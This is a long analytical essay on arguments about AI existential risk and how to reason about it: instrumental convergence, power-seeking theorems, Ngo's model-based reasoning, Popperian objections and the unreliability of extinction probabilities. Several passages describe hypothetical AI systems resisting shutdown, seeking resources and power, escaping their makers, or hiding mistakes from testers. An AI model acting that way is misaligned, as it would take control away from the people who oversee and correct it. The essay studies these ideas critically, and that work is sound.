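Yudkowsky's main example of deep knowledge is Einstein's discovery of general relativity, his theory of gravity. Einstein asked what the known laws of physics had in common. He thought, for instance, that nobody should be able to tell whether they were accelerating one way or the rest of the universe was accelerating the other way. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that Einstein then reasoned in his armchair for years without making a mistake that he needed more experimental evidence to correct.

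The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that this isn't what happened. Einstein spent more than a year on a mistaken approach, and he abandoned it partly because of Mercury's orbit. The orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's laws can explain, and Einstein's earlier theory accounted for only 18 of them.

Shimi accepts the correction but thinks most of the point still holds. Einstein narrowed a vast number of possible equations to a handful by reasoning about what physical laws are like, and then needed only a few numbers to choose among them. That seems a fair description of Einstein, but it gives less support to confident armchair reasoning about superintelligence, where nobody has an observation like Mercury's orbit to check their conclusions against. Einstein also spent much of his later life using the same sort of principles to look for a theory that would unite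 gravity with electromagnetism, and never found one.

### Why very different goals lead to the same behaviour

The best-known pattern in arguments about AI is usually called instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a standard statement of it in 2012. He argued that some intermediate aims would help an agent reach its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

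Suppose one AI system has the goal of proving theorems and another has the goal of selling shoes. Both would do better with more computers and more money, and worse if somebody switched them off. To resist being switched off, either system would only need to plan well enough to recognize that staying on helps it reach its goal, with no fear of death or love of power required.

Such agents can come into conflict with people, or with each other, even when their goals don't clash. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes could satisfy both. But if there isn't enough energy for both projects, each has a reason to take the other's share.

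If the pattern holds, a harmless-sounding goal doesn't make a capable agent harmless, and people can't rely on the off switch, because an agent that expects to be switched off has a reason to prevent it. The pattern has exceptions, such as an agent whose only goal is to be off by noon. Nobody can use the pattern to predict which goals a particular AI system will have, when a dangerous system will exist, or whether that system would get its resources by theft or by earning wages.

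In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky argued over whether people could build a highly intelligent AI that wasn't dangerous. Ngo thought an AI system might become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that drives red cars very well but couldn't easily learn to drive blue ones. He thought advanced mathematics and manipulating people, like driving red and blue cars, have too much in common for a system to master one and not easily learn the other. He admitted that he had had little success explaining what mathematics and manipulation have in common. He also allowed that a fairly shallow system might prove one famous conjecture just beyond human reach by memorising enough patterns.

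Yudkowsky made a larger concession in the same conversation. He said that his account of intelligence rules out "very very little". He thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build almost any kind of superintelligence, even one that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He expects disaster because people without the textbook will have to get several dangerous things right quickly and on the first try. His case differs from that of the engineer, who knows that no inventor will ever build the wheel, because it depends on a judgement about how competent people will be in the time they have.

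### Easy calls and hard calls

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy calls about the future from hard ones. They argue that it is often fairly easy to predict that people will eventually build something the laws of physics allow, such as a flying machine or a rocket to the Moon, but much harder to predict when. Their main claim about AI doesn't predict when. They say that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present techniques and present understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They also tell a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers, but they present it as one way things could go and don't expect events to follow it.

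A prediction that something will eventually happen can be easy to make and correct, yet still be of little use. Someone who told Leonardo da Vinci that people would one day fly would have been right, but it took four hundred years, and nobody in 1500 needed to plan for it. A government deciding what to do about AI this year also needs some view on the harder question of timing.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat numbers differently. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he had avoided turning his intuitions about when advanced AI would arrive into probabilities, because he feared the probabilities would be stupider than the intuitions. Soares gives figures when asked, but his "more than 50%" chance that humanity doesn't have another decade is partly a claim about timing, and it is much less certain than the book's title.

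### How strong is the force?

Someone who accepts the pattern can still ask how much it will matter in practice. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people who worry about AI often treat any force above zero as if it had no limit. For example, they assume that pressure to build agents will produce extreme agents almost at once, and that a pause in AI development will last no time at all if it can't last forever. She calls this diagnosis a weak guess that may be unfair.

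Her essay also gives an example of a strong incentive that took years to have an effect. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. About 300,000 Americans were dying of bacterial illness every year, so a drug would have been enormously valuable, but nobody seriously tried to develop one from the mould until 1939.

The perpetual-motion example makes this problem easy to miss. Friction always takes energy out of the wheel and nothing puts any back, so even a little friction eventually stops it. The engineer needs to know only the direction of the force. With AI, forces act in opposing directions. Companies want AI systems that can pursue goals without supervision, but not ones that do alarming things their customers never asked for. As Grace notes, employers often prefer a worker who predictably follows the rules to one who advances the company's interests in unforeseen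 ways.

Grace's argument depends on what it means to have a goal. The pattern applies most clearly to an agent that always takes whatever action best serves its goal. Such an agent has a reason to control anything that might help. No physical system can always find the best action, because the calculations are too large. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to make houses tidy, such as taking over a mop factory. AI systems may end up somewhere between this robot and the perfect planner. Nobody knows how close they will get to that ideal or how close would be dangerous.

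An agent's goals may also be too short-term for the pattern to have much effect. A chess player who cares only about winning her current timed game has no reason to raise money for better chess computers.

Soares replied to Grace on Twitter that systems that don't pursue goals so thoroughly can exist, but they won't matter. He presumably meant that the most capable systems will shape the future, however many modest ones people build. If a hundred companies sell modest assistants and one builds a system that pursues its goals relentlessly, people aren't safe just because the average system is harmless.

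This is a good reply if one planner could defeat everyone else. Grace doubts that an agent somewhat smarter than any person could, because most human power comes from many people sharing knowledge and working together. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive at the time, working on it. But she accepts that a large group of AI systems might together outdo a large group of people, and that AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. Her objection is therefore more reassuring about the first dangerous system than about a world with millions of them.

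### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to turn the pattern into mathematics. The best-known attempt is a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. To illustrate the idea, suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and choose one of three others. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes, one to each. Shutdown is the best choice in 6 of them, and staying on is best in the other 18.

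Turner and colleagues define a position's power, roughly, as the value of the best future an agent can reach from it, averaged over the different things the agent might value. In the small case, shutdown has a power of 2.5, the average of the four values. Staying on has a power of 3.75, because the best of its three outcomes is worth 4 in three quarters of the orders and 3 in the rest. Their theorems extend this to much larger problems, where positions with more options tend to have more power and keeping options open tends to be the best choice.

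In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026), the philosopher with the very low estimate of the risk, doesn't dispute the mathematics but denies that it supports the fear of catastrophe. He points out that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that an AI system will want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Showing that power would be useful to the system, or even that the system will seek some, isn't enough.

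He then changes Turner's example by replacing the single shutdown outcome with a place called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it can do many harmless things, such as counting sheep. If there are nine ways to count sheep and three outcomes outside, the best outcome lies in Dreamland in 9 of every 12 orders. By the same counting as before, most agents should choose to go there. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If they wouldn't, because nine ways of counting sheep are no more attractive than one, then counting options was a poor guide to behaviour in Turner's example too.

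Thorstad also objects to treating every ordering of values as a serious possibility. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a man who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that man. His upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and engineers don't train AI systems at random either.

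In 2015, Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen published an earlier theorem about an agent that divides resources among the regions of a universe and is willing to drain the regions it cares nothing about. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that such theorems often concern agents with little moral understanding or motivation. Someone still has to argue that real AI systems will be like these agents.

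A defender of the pattern can stop counting options and keep most of the original argument. The shoe-selling system gains nothing from Dreamland, however many sheep there are, because nobody there buys shoes. It resists shutdown because it couldn't sell shoes after being shut down, regardless of the number of options. But this reasoning works only if the system gives far more weight to selling shoes than to people, so the argument now depends on which goals training produces.

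Thorstad is fairly optimistic here. AI systems have been known to learn the wrong goal. For example, engineers trained a game-playing agent to open chests with keys, but it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that this was a very simple system, and that one trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to go wrong this way. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI system, whether it would give every living person a tumour in order to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

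The refusal shows that GPT-4o could tell what the right answer was. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do over a long task with nobody watching. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to say so, and Yudkowsky would expect a dangerous system to give the same answer as a safe one. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find out what training does to an AI system's goals, which they can't learn from a list of possible goals or a polite reply.

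## The case for judging whole models

Thorstad and Yudkowsky could agree on every word of GPT-4o's refusal and still disagree about how its successors will behave, because they have different pictures of what training does to an AI system. Ngo, who had asked Yudkowsky for advance predictions in 2021, argued in 2024 that people should judge such pictures, which he calls models, as wholes. A weather model, for example, tracks temperature, pressure and humidity in many places and yields thousands of forecasts. Ngo thinks that a model can be more or less true and that giving credences to separate statements works well only in simple cases.

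### Statements that are partly true

A credence in a statement makes sense only if the statement will turn out either true or false. "It will rain in Vienna tomorrow" comes close enough to meeting this condition, but "AI will disempower humanity" may not. Suppose that in 2060 AI systems run most companies and draft most laws, people live comfortably, and voters could switch the systems off but never do. Someone who had given the statement a 30% probability could watch all this happen and still not know whether humanity had been disempowered, and more facts about 2060 wouldn't help her decide.

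Ngo uses more everyday examples. If he says there is a shop 500 metres from his house, he is roughly right, but wrong if the distance is taken to the nearest metre. He also borrows a joke about a man who says there is water in the refrigerator and, when asked where, replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

Partial truth causes more trouble when people reason from one statement to another. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and by definition every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre. It seems to follow that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from the Earth's centre, which would mean there are no mountains. Ngo avoids this conclusion by separating what is true within the model from how well the model fits the Earth. Within the spherical model, the distances are exactly equal. How well the model fits the Earth depends partly on what one wants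 it for. It is useful in astronomy but useless for choosing where to ski.

Physicists know that general relativity can't be exactly right, because it conflicts with quantum mechanics. Newton's mechanics is further from the truth, and Aristotle's is further still. Someone who considered only the probability that each theory is exactly true would put all three near zero and miss the differences in how close they are to the truth.

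Most models also contain more than anyone can put into sentences. A woman may know that her brother will hate a party without being able to list the facts about him that she is relying on. Engineers can read every number inside a neural network and still be unable to say what it has learned about the world.

Ngo admits that he can't define a degree of truth. The philosopher of science Karl Popper tried to, but his definition failed on technical grounds. Machine learning researchers score a model by its errors, but the score depends heavily on the test data.

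### Wentworth's hidden variables

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agreed that Ngo had pointed to real problems but thought probability theory could already handle them. Suppose a friend says that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years. She may or may not count people as surviving humans if they have copied their minds onto computers or are frozen until someone revives them. Wentworth would add a hidden variable to his model of the world for what she meant, then use Bayes' rule to update on her words and the rest of the conversation. He might remain uncertain about her meaning even if he knew every physical fact about her, since she may never have thought about frozen people.

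Wentworth points out that physicists are already uncertain about temperature even when there is nothing left to find out, odd as that seems. In the standard model of a gas, the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities spread. Someone who measures the velocities can estimate the temperature, but a slightly hotter or cooler gas could have produced the same ones. With 200 particles moving along a line, the estimate is uncertain by about 10%, the square root of 2/200. With all the particles in a real balloon, the uncertainty is tiny but not zero.

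Ngo replied that vagueness differs from uncertainty because only uncertainty obeys the laws of probability. If Wentworth gives "the Earth is a sphere" a credence of at least 0.8, allowing for the looseness of the word "sphere", he must also give at least 0.8 to anything that follows from it. That includes the false claim that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre.

Wentworth could answer that the word "sphere" changes meaning during the argument. If it means something roughly round, the Earth is a sphere, and the points on its surface are roughly equally far from its centre. If it means an exact sphere, both claims are false. Ngo expects clever replies like this and doubts that any of them addresses the main problem. This one seems to work for the Earth, but only for someone who already knows how the Earth differs from an exact sphere and which differences matter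 to the speaker. With "AI will disempower humanity", people would have to describe the possible futures in some detail before they could say which of them the hidden variable picks out, and they would then be discussing models, as Ngo wants.

He later regretted opening his argument with partial truth. He thinks most formal theories of partial truth are useless, and he had mainly wanted to persuade people to reason in terms of models.

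### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

Bayes' rule shifts credence between hypotheses that somebody has already stated. This is enough for guessing whether a stranger is called Mark. Learning that the stranger is a man rules out about half the possibilities, which Bayesians call one bit of evidence, and twenty bits would pick out one possibility in a million. Physicists have spent decades trying to unite general relativity with quantum mechanics. Ngo says that if everyone with a doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit, the physicists would have succeeded many times over. He thinks they haven't because most of the work of science is constructing a theory that might be right, and Bayes' rule provides no method for that.

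A Bayesian can assign some credence, say 30%, to "something nobody has thought of". But she can't update it properly, because she can't say how probable any evidence would be under a theory she can't describe.

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal reasoner that avoids the difficulty. It starts by treating every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what it will observe, and gives shorter programs more credence. No real computer could run it, and Ngo thinks it is too unlike any real thinker to serve as a guide.

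Like The Violet Hour, Ngo concludes that Bayesian methods suit cases in which the list of hypotheses is already complete, and he adds that exactly one of them must be true. An election with two candidates comes close to meeting these conditions, but superintelligence doesn't, because nobody has a sophisticated model of one. Ngo therefore thinks nobody should be very confident about it. This counts equally against people who are nearly sure of catastrophe and those who are nearly sure of safety.

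### A market in statements

In 2026 Ngo proposed a starting point for the general case, drawn from work on uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from an awkward consequence of the probability laws. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That follows from arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. But a person who hasn't calculated the digit should give it a probability of about 10%.

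Their solution is a simulated market. A share in a statement pays out like Sophia's $1 ticket on the weather, so a price of 10 cents represents a credence of 0.1. A separate process slowly proves theorems and publishes them. The traders are computer programs that read the price history each day and place orders. One of them might detect that statements of a certain form keep turning out true, and buy a share in the next one at 60 cents before the process has proved it. When the proof arrives, the trader makes 40 cents.

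The algorithm sets each day's prices by working out how the traders would respond and finding prices at which their combined orders could gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. The most they can gain is 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and half the previous day's limit on each day after that, so the total never reaches $1. Such prices exist only if traders adjust their orders gradually. For example, a statement might be that its own price will be below 50 cents. Below that price, a share in the statement is worth $1 and a trader should buy, while at 50 cents or above it is worthless and the trader should sell. No price would work if the trader switched abruptly, but if it changes its orders gradually, there is a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells.

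Garrabrant and colleagues call a market a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited amount. A trader is efficient if its daily computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. This condition is weaker than the Dutch book test, which allows no sure profits at all. They prove from it that the market learns to give about 10% to each possible value of a distant digit of π, if no efficient program can predict the digits. They also prove that the market's prices come to match the prices it expects to set later, much as Carlsmith's averaging rule requires. But they describe their algorithm as impractical. It wastes computing power, and they can't show that it would learn any of this within a useful time.

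### Why wealth resembles truth

Ngo imagines the same market running on observations of the world. Each statement's price would be its credence, but the traders would have no credences attached to them. He thinks this makes traders more like scientific theories than Bayesian hypotheses are. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to every possible observation, whereas a trader can specialise. A trader built on the law of conservation of energy could decline to bet on the half-life of tritium, which that law doesn't determine. Similarly, a trader built on instrumental convergence might bet heavily that capable agents will resist being switched off and place no bet on when anyone will build them.

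Several traders can also be right at once about different subjects, and new ones keep joining. Those that predict well grow richer, which gives them more influence on prices. A trader's wealth is therefore somewhat like a degree of truth for its whole model, because it builds up from many successes. The credence in a single statement is then a by-product of the richer traders' bets.

Ngo names four gaps between this market and science, one of which concerns old evidence. Traders earn nothing from events that happened before they joined, so general relativity would get no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, which had puzzled astronomers for decades before Einstein. Physicists did give the theory credit for this, and Ngo thinks they were right to give it some.

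Traders can also get rich without a model of anything. Suppose a share in "A or B" costs 40 cents and a share in "A" costs 50. A trader that buys the cheaper share and sells the more expensive one keeps 10 cents and can't lose, since "A or B" is true whenever A is. It can do this without estimating how likely either statement is. Ngo expects traders with real insight, especially in science, to eventually make the most money, but he would like a proof.

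Scientists usually improve old theories, and a theory keeps most of its credit after somebody corrects one mistake in it. In the market, however, a corrected trader is a new trader with no record. Ngo suggests that traders might give money to or invest in one another, although he isn't sure that this would add anything important.

A trader's wealth is still an imperfect measure of how true it is. If a mostly true trader splits $100 among a hundred near copies of itself, each copy has only $1 but is about as true as the original. A contrarian may also get rich by being right when the crowd is wrong, and overtake a trader that is right more often but usually agrees with the crowd.

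One reader of Ngo's essay objected that wealth means even less than this in the actual algorithm, which gives every trader a budget that limits its losses and never drops a trader for doing badly. The reader argued that the algorithm's guarantees hold however the designer sets the budgets, and preferred a related design that stops consulting hypotheses once they go broke. Ngo could reply that a trader's winnings, unlike its budget, depend on its record. But two markets that had seen the same evidence could still rank the same traders differently if they started with different budgets. Bayesians who start from different priors have much the same problem.

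### Predicting before and after the fact

Shapira imagined a drunk man who flips a coin ten times, gets a jumble of heads and tails, and announces that this coin always produces exactly that sequence. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing the sequence, while the coin he describes would be certain to. The likelihood ratio therefore favours his theory by 1,024 to 1, but nobody should believe him.

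Shapira puts the chance that the coin is a trick coin of some kind at about 3%. Before the flips, a trick coin could have been made for any of the 1,024 sequences, so the theory that turned out to fit started with a credence of 0.03/1,024. The two factors of 1,024 cancel, and the chance of a trick coin is still about 3%.

Now suppose the man writes the sequence down first, and a guest gives him a 3% chance of having a coin that is certain to produce it. The same ten flips multiply her odds of 3 to 97 by 1,024, which brings them to about 32 to 1, a credence of 97%.

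So a Bayesian who keeps perfect track of credences needs no special rule in favour of advance predictions, because evidence counts the same whether it came before or after the theory. Solomonoff's reasoner automatically lowers a program's starting credence for any data written into it. Each extra binary digit halves that credence, so including a record of ten coin flips divides it by 1,024.

Ngo argues for treating them differently because people can't do this bookkeeping. A scientist's theory is partly in his head, and he needs extra assumptions to get a prediction out of it. He can adjust those assumptions to fit known results without noticing. Another reader added that scientists range from imperfect to terrible at judging how complicated a theory is, and that scientific practice relies on such judgements as little as it can. An advance prediction removes much of the need for them, because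 nobody can adjust a theory to fit a result that doesn't exist yet.

Retrodictions, which explain evidence already in hand, still deserve some credit, and more when the theory leaves little room for adjustment. Einstein's theory had no free parameter that he could tune to fit Mercury's orbit. Someone who explains an AI system's misbehaviour after reading about it has usually had much more freedom to fit the explanation to the facts. The explanation would deserve more weight if they had written down beforehand which systems would misbehave in that way and which wouldn't.

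### Doing without credences

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast *Increments*, go further than Ngo. Both trained in machine learning, and they don't object to probabilities that come from data. But they follow Popper, who held that people learn by making bold guesses and then trying hard to refute them. When Shapira asked for their P(doom) in a 2024 debate, Chugg said his number would vary wildly from day to day, and Masrani said that, on principle, he never puts numbers on his beliefs.

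Masrani's main argument was Popper's contrast between content and probability. The content of a statement is everything that follows from it. "It will rain on Monday and Tuesday" has more content than "It will rain on Monday", and it is less likely to be true. If each day has a 50% chance of rain and the days are independent, the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25. In general, adding a claim can never raise the probability:

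P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

"Either it will rain on Monday or it won't" is certain to be true but doesn't help anyone plan. Masrani said that people who only wanted high probabilities could fill their textbooks with statements like that. Scientists prefer theories like Newton's and Einstein's, which make many claims about the world and could easily have been wrong. Likewise, "something will go wrong with AI" is safe to say but uninformative. The claim that AI systems trained in a certain way will hide their mistakes from testers is more likely to be wrong, but an engineer could use it.

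This is a good argument against choosing theories for their high probability, but few Bayesians do that. A forecaster given a set list of questions can't improve her score by answering easier ones, and a person who buys fire insurance is preparing for a fire she thinks improbable.

High content alone doesn't make a theory good either. Shapira imagined an ancient Greek who explains the sunrise by saying that the god Helios drives a chariot across the sky, and adds that Helios wears golden sandals and is a friend of Zeus. Chugg answered that a theory's content must have observable consequences. The sandals add none, whereas the theory that the Earth spins and orbits the Sun also has consequences for the seasons.

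The drunk man's theory is harder for Masrani and Chugg because it has plenty of observable content, specifying the next ten flips exactly. They wanted to flip the coin again. When Shapira insisted on an answer first, Chugg said the theory was very implausible, because he couldn't see how anyone would control the coin. Shapira gave similar reasons, along with a 97% probability that the coin was ordinary. Chugg replied that he and Masrani were offering the reasons without the number. Still, they had judged how plausible the theory was before testing it. People deciding whether to build a superintelligence may have to do the same, because they can't count on another test.

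Chugg also asked how a Bayesian would design a satellite. Engineers use general relativity, which they know is wrong somewhere, and they don't mix it with rival theories in proportion to their credences. Shapira answered that he needs a high credence only in the prediction that the satellite will work, and that every theory he takes seriously agrees on that. His answer partly addresses Ngo's point about theories that are strictly false, since a person can bet on what a theory predicts without believing all of it. It helps less with superintelligence, where the theories people take seriously make different predictions.

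Shapira's other replies were about betting. He offered $1,000 against $10 on either candidate in the coming American presidential election, and Chugg agreed to take the bet. Taking it makes sense only if Chugg gives his candidate at least a 10/1,010 chance of winning, or about 1%. Chugg agreed that if the $1,000 kept shrinking, he would at some point refuse, but he objected to treating a number obtained this way as the same kind of thing as a frequency in a data set. Shapira also cited the record of prediction markets as evidence that probabilities for one-off events can be accurate. Chugg called betting the biggest challenge to his view.

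In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, a letter to a friendly opponent, Masrani (2020) explains why he distrusts such numbers. The philosopher Toby Ord started his estimate of AI risk from the overall view of experts, who gave AI about a one in two chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too and puts the chance at 0.00001%. Nobody would learn anything, because each man would have said how sure he felt without saying why.

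He also argues that no probability can be right when the outcome depends on what people will discover. What people learn doesn't affect whether a volcano erupts, but Malthus's prediction of mass starvation failed because he couldn't foresee later knowledge. Predictions about superintelligence could fail for the same reason. That is a good reason to expect current estimates to change, but people who must act now have to do so without that later knowledge, and new discoveries could also make AI more dangerous.

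Masrani recommends making decisions by inventing options and criticising them until one survives. When a friend asked him whether to leave a job, Masrani asked whether the friend could go part-time or take a leave of absence, instead of estimating the value of leaving and of staying. This is sensible advice, and assigning probabilities to leaving and staying would never have produced it. But criticising an option often involves judging how likely something is. In an example from Scott Alexander that Masrani discusses, a president learns that an alien spacecraft is approaching and alerts the army but not the banana plantations. Masrani says the president would reject alerting the plantations because it would accomplish nothing. The president can only think that if he considers it unlikely that the aliens are coming for bananas.

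Refusing to give a number also does not settle how worried to be. In the 2020 letter, Masrani wrote that critics had talked him out of doing nothing about unaligned AI and that people needed to act. In the 2024 debate, he put AI doom in the same category as the Mayan apocalypse.

### What an assessor would do differently

Suppose a foundation gives a researcher a month to report on the danger from the next generation of AI systems. If she followed Masrani and Chugg, she would state the argument for danger in a form that somebody could refute and send it to the people most likely to try. She would also look for options beyond funding safety work or not funding it, and she would give no probability of catastrophe. Shapira would want her to add one, so that the foundation's directors needn't guess how sure she is. Under Wentworth's approach, she would give separate figures for the different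 things "catastrophe" might mean.

Ngo would have her spend most of the month on the models. In one, training produces systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. In another, companies find and fix such faults much as they do in other products. She would ask what the supporters of each model had predicted before the evidence came in, and which questions each model leaves unanswered. She would also try to build a model that neither side has proposed.

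If none of the models had a good record, Ngo would advise relying more on habits and traditions that have worked before, even where nobody knows why they worked. For new technology, these might include testing it and releasing it slowly. Yudkowsky expects testing to fail with superintelligence. The researcher can't use testing's past record to settle whether Yudkowsky is right, because that record comes from machines less capable than the engineers who tested them.

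## The case against using extinction probabilities in policy

A foundation can fund safety research on one adviser's judgement because it is spending its own money, but a government that forbids a company to release an AI system places a burden on people who never agreed to it and owes them an explanation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think no estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is good enough to justify such a ban to them. They argued this in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

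Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academics estimating the probability of extinction, or to companies using the estimates privately. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby needn't explain them, because people are free to ignore them. But a minister who acts on a forecaster's odds has to justify them to the public, and she can only get the justification from the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One of their examples is a ban on companies releasing AI systems for anyone to download and modify. A small clinic that keeps its records with such a system would lose money under the ban, and if the minister told the owner that experts put the risk at 5%, the owner could fairly ask how they arrived at that number.

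Some people now want much more burdensome restrictions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), Lifland called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

### Frequencies, theories and guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. The most familiar is to count past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and although it has to decide who counts as similar, its estimate might vary by only about 20% depending on that choice. Choosing comparable cases is harder for political events. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, so someone estimating the chance that Greece would leave could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

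People have compared extinction from AI to the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these cases involved building a superintelligence or losing control of one, and most of the uncertainty is about those events. A reader of the essay proposed a comparison to meetings between unequal societies, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. That comparison applies only if AI systems become something like a separate people with their own interests, which sceptics doubt.

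A good theory can provide a probability without a count of past cases. Sherlock Holmes put his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds after working out that the man was searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them. Astronomers combine theory with counting to estimate the danger from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from the pattern how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

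The same method is much less trustworthy when physics doesn't govern the process. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal tried it on terrorism. Researchers had collected data on more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years and found that the death tolls followed a regular curve. Blogger titotal extended the curve to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next fifty years. But the curve had held over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the extension covered a further factor of ten million. If the curve bent down very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times smaller.

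Nobody has even that much data on deaths from superintelligence. Some forecasters estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation. Even a correct date would leave open whether people would lose control. Yudkowsky might answer that instrumental convergence is a theory of how they would, but nobody can calculate a probability from it without adding a lot of judgement.

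Judgement is the only remaining source for these probabilities. A forecaster can have sound intuitions that she can't explain, but her listeners then have to trust her, and people who have thought hard about the question disagree widely. Some of their estimates still differed by a factor of a hundred after a tournament in which they spent months trying to persuade each other. In October 2026, Irving's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. A month earlier, Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* had called the risk "completely unquantifiable". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complained that journalists rarely asked where such figures came from and assumed that the people building the technology must know best.

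### How far off a guess can be

Someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania can still rule out 20 billion, and can rule out a few hundred because she would have heard of a country that small. According to titotal, this leaves a range of about five orders of magnitude. The probability of a catastrophe has no such lower limit, so a bad guess can be wrong by much more.

The wording of the question can also change the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. A follow-up survey gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency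 of an uncertain guess to stay near whatever number a person has just seen. Either wording could have misled people, since hardly anyone asked for a percentage answers 0.00001%.

The respondents were members of the public, and someone who has studied AI for years is probably harder to sway. But she may still make a mistake that titotal illustrates with a man called Ed. A friend asks Ed for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure there won't be one, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his answer 700 times too high. Karnofsky's modesty probabilities arise the same way. But Ed's ignorance misleads him only because such eruptions are very rare, and people who worry about AI deny that extinction is comparably unlikely once somebody builds a superintelligence.

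Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates as a group are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who already worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. This is reasonable, although people who stay out of both fields may be unusually unworried for reasons equally unrelated to the evidence.

### Why small probabilities escape scoring

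Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions may not justify an estimate she can't explain. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, they say, nobody should believe her, because skill at predicting elections need not carry over to predicting alien landings. They add that even a long record on closely related questions would be little evidence that her estimates of small probabilities are accurate.

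Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each of them 0.1%, and one of the two is right. The chance that none of the disasters happens is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) if the first forecaster is right and 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰) if the second is.

| Disasters that happen, out of 100 | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 90% |
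| One | 37% | 9% |
| Two or more | 26% | 0.5% |

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred independent possible disasters a 1% chance, and a second gives each a 0.1% chance. If none happens, the likelihood ratio favours the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1, so someone who began with no preference between them would now be about 71% sure that the second was right. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 330 possible disasters, none of which happened. If the two estimates were one in a million and one in ten million, it would take more than three million.

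Brier scores don't help much in comparing the two forecasters. If no disaster happens, the first forecaster's total squared error is only 0.0099 higher than the second's. She can make up that difference on a single ordinary question by assigning 72% to an event that then happens, when her rival assigns it 70%.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a more extreme example. Two forecasters, F and G, answer separate sets of questions, and the true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability, but G never gives a probability below 1%, so F is the better forecaster. Each would have to answer about a trillion questions for there to be a 95% chance that F's Brier score is better than G's. They would need about a hundred million questions each with the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability she gave to what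 happened.

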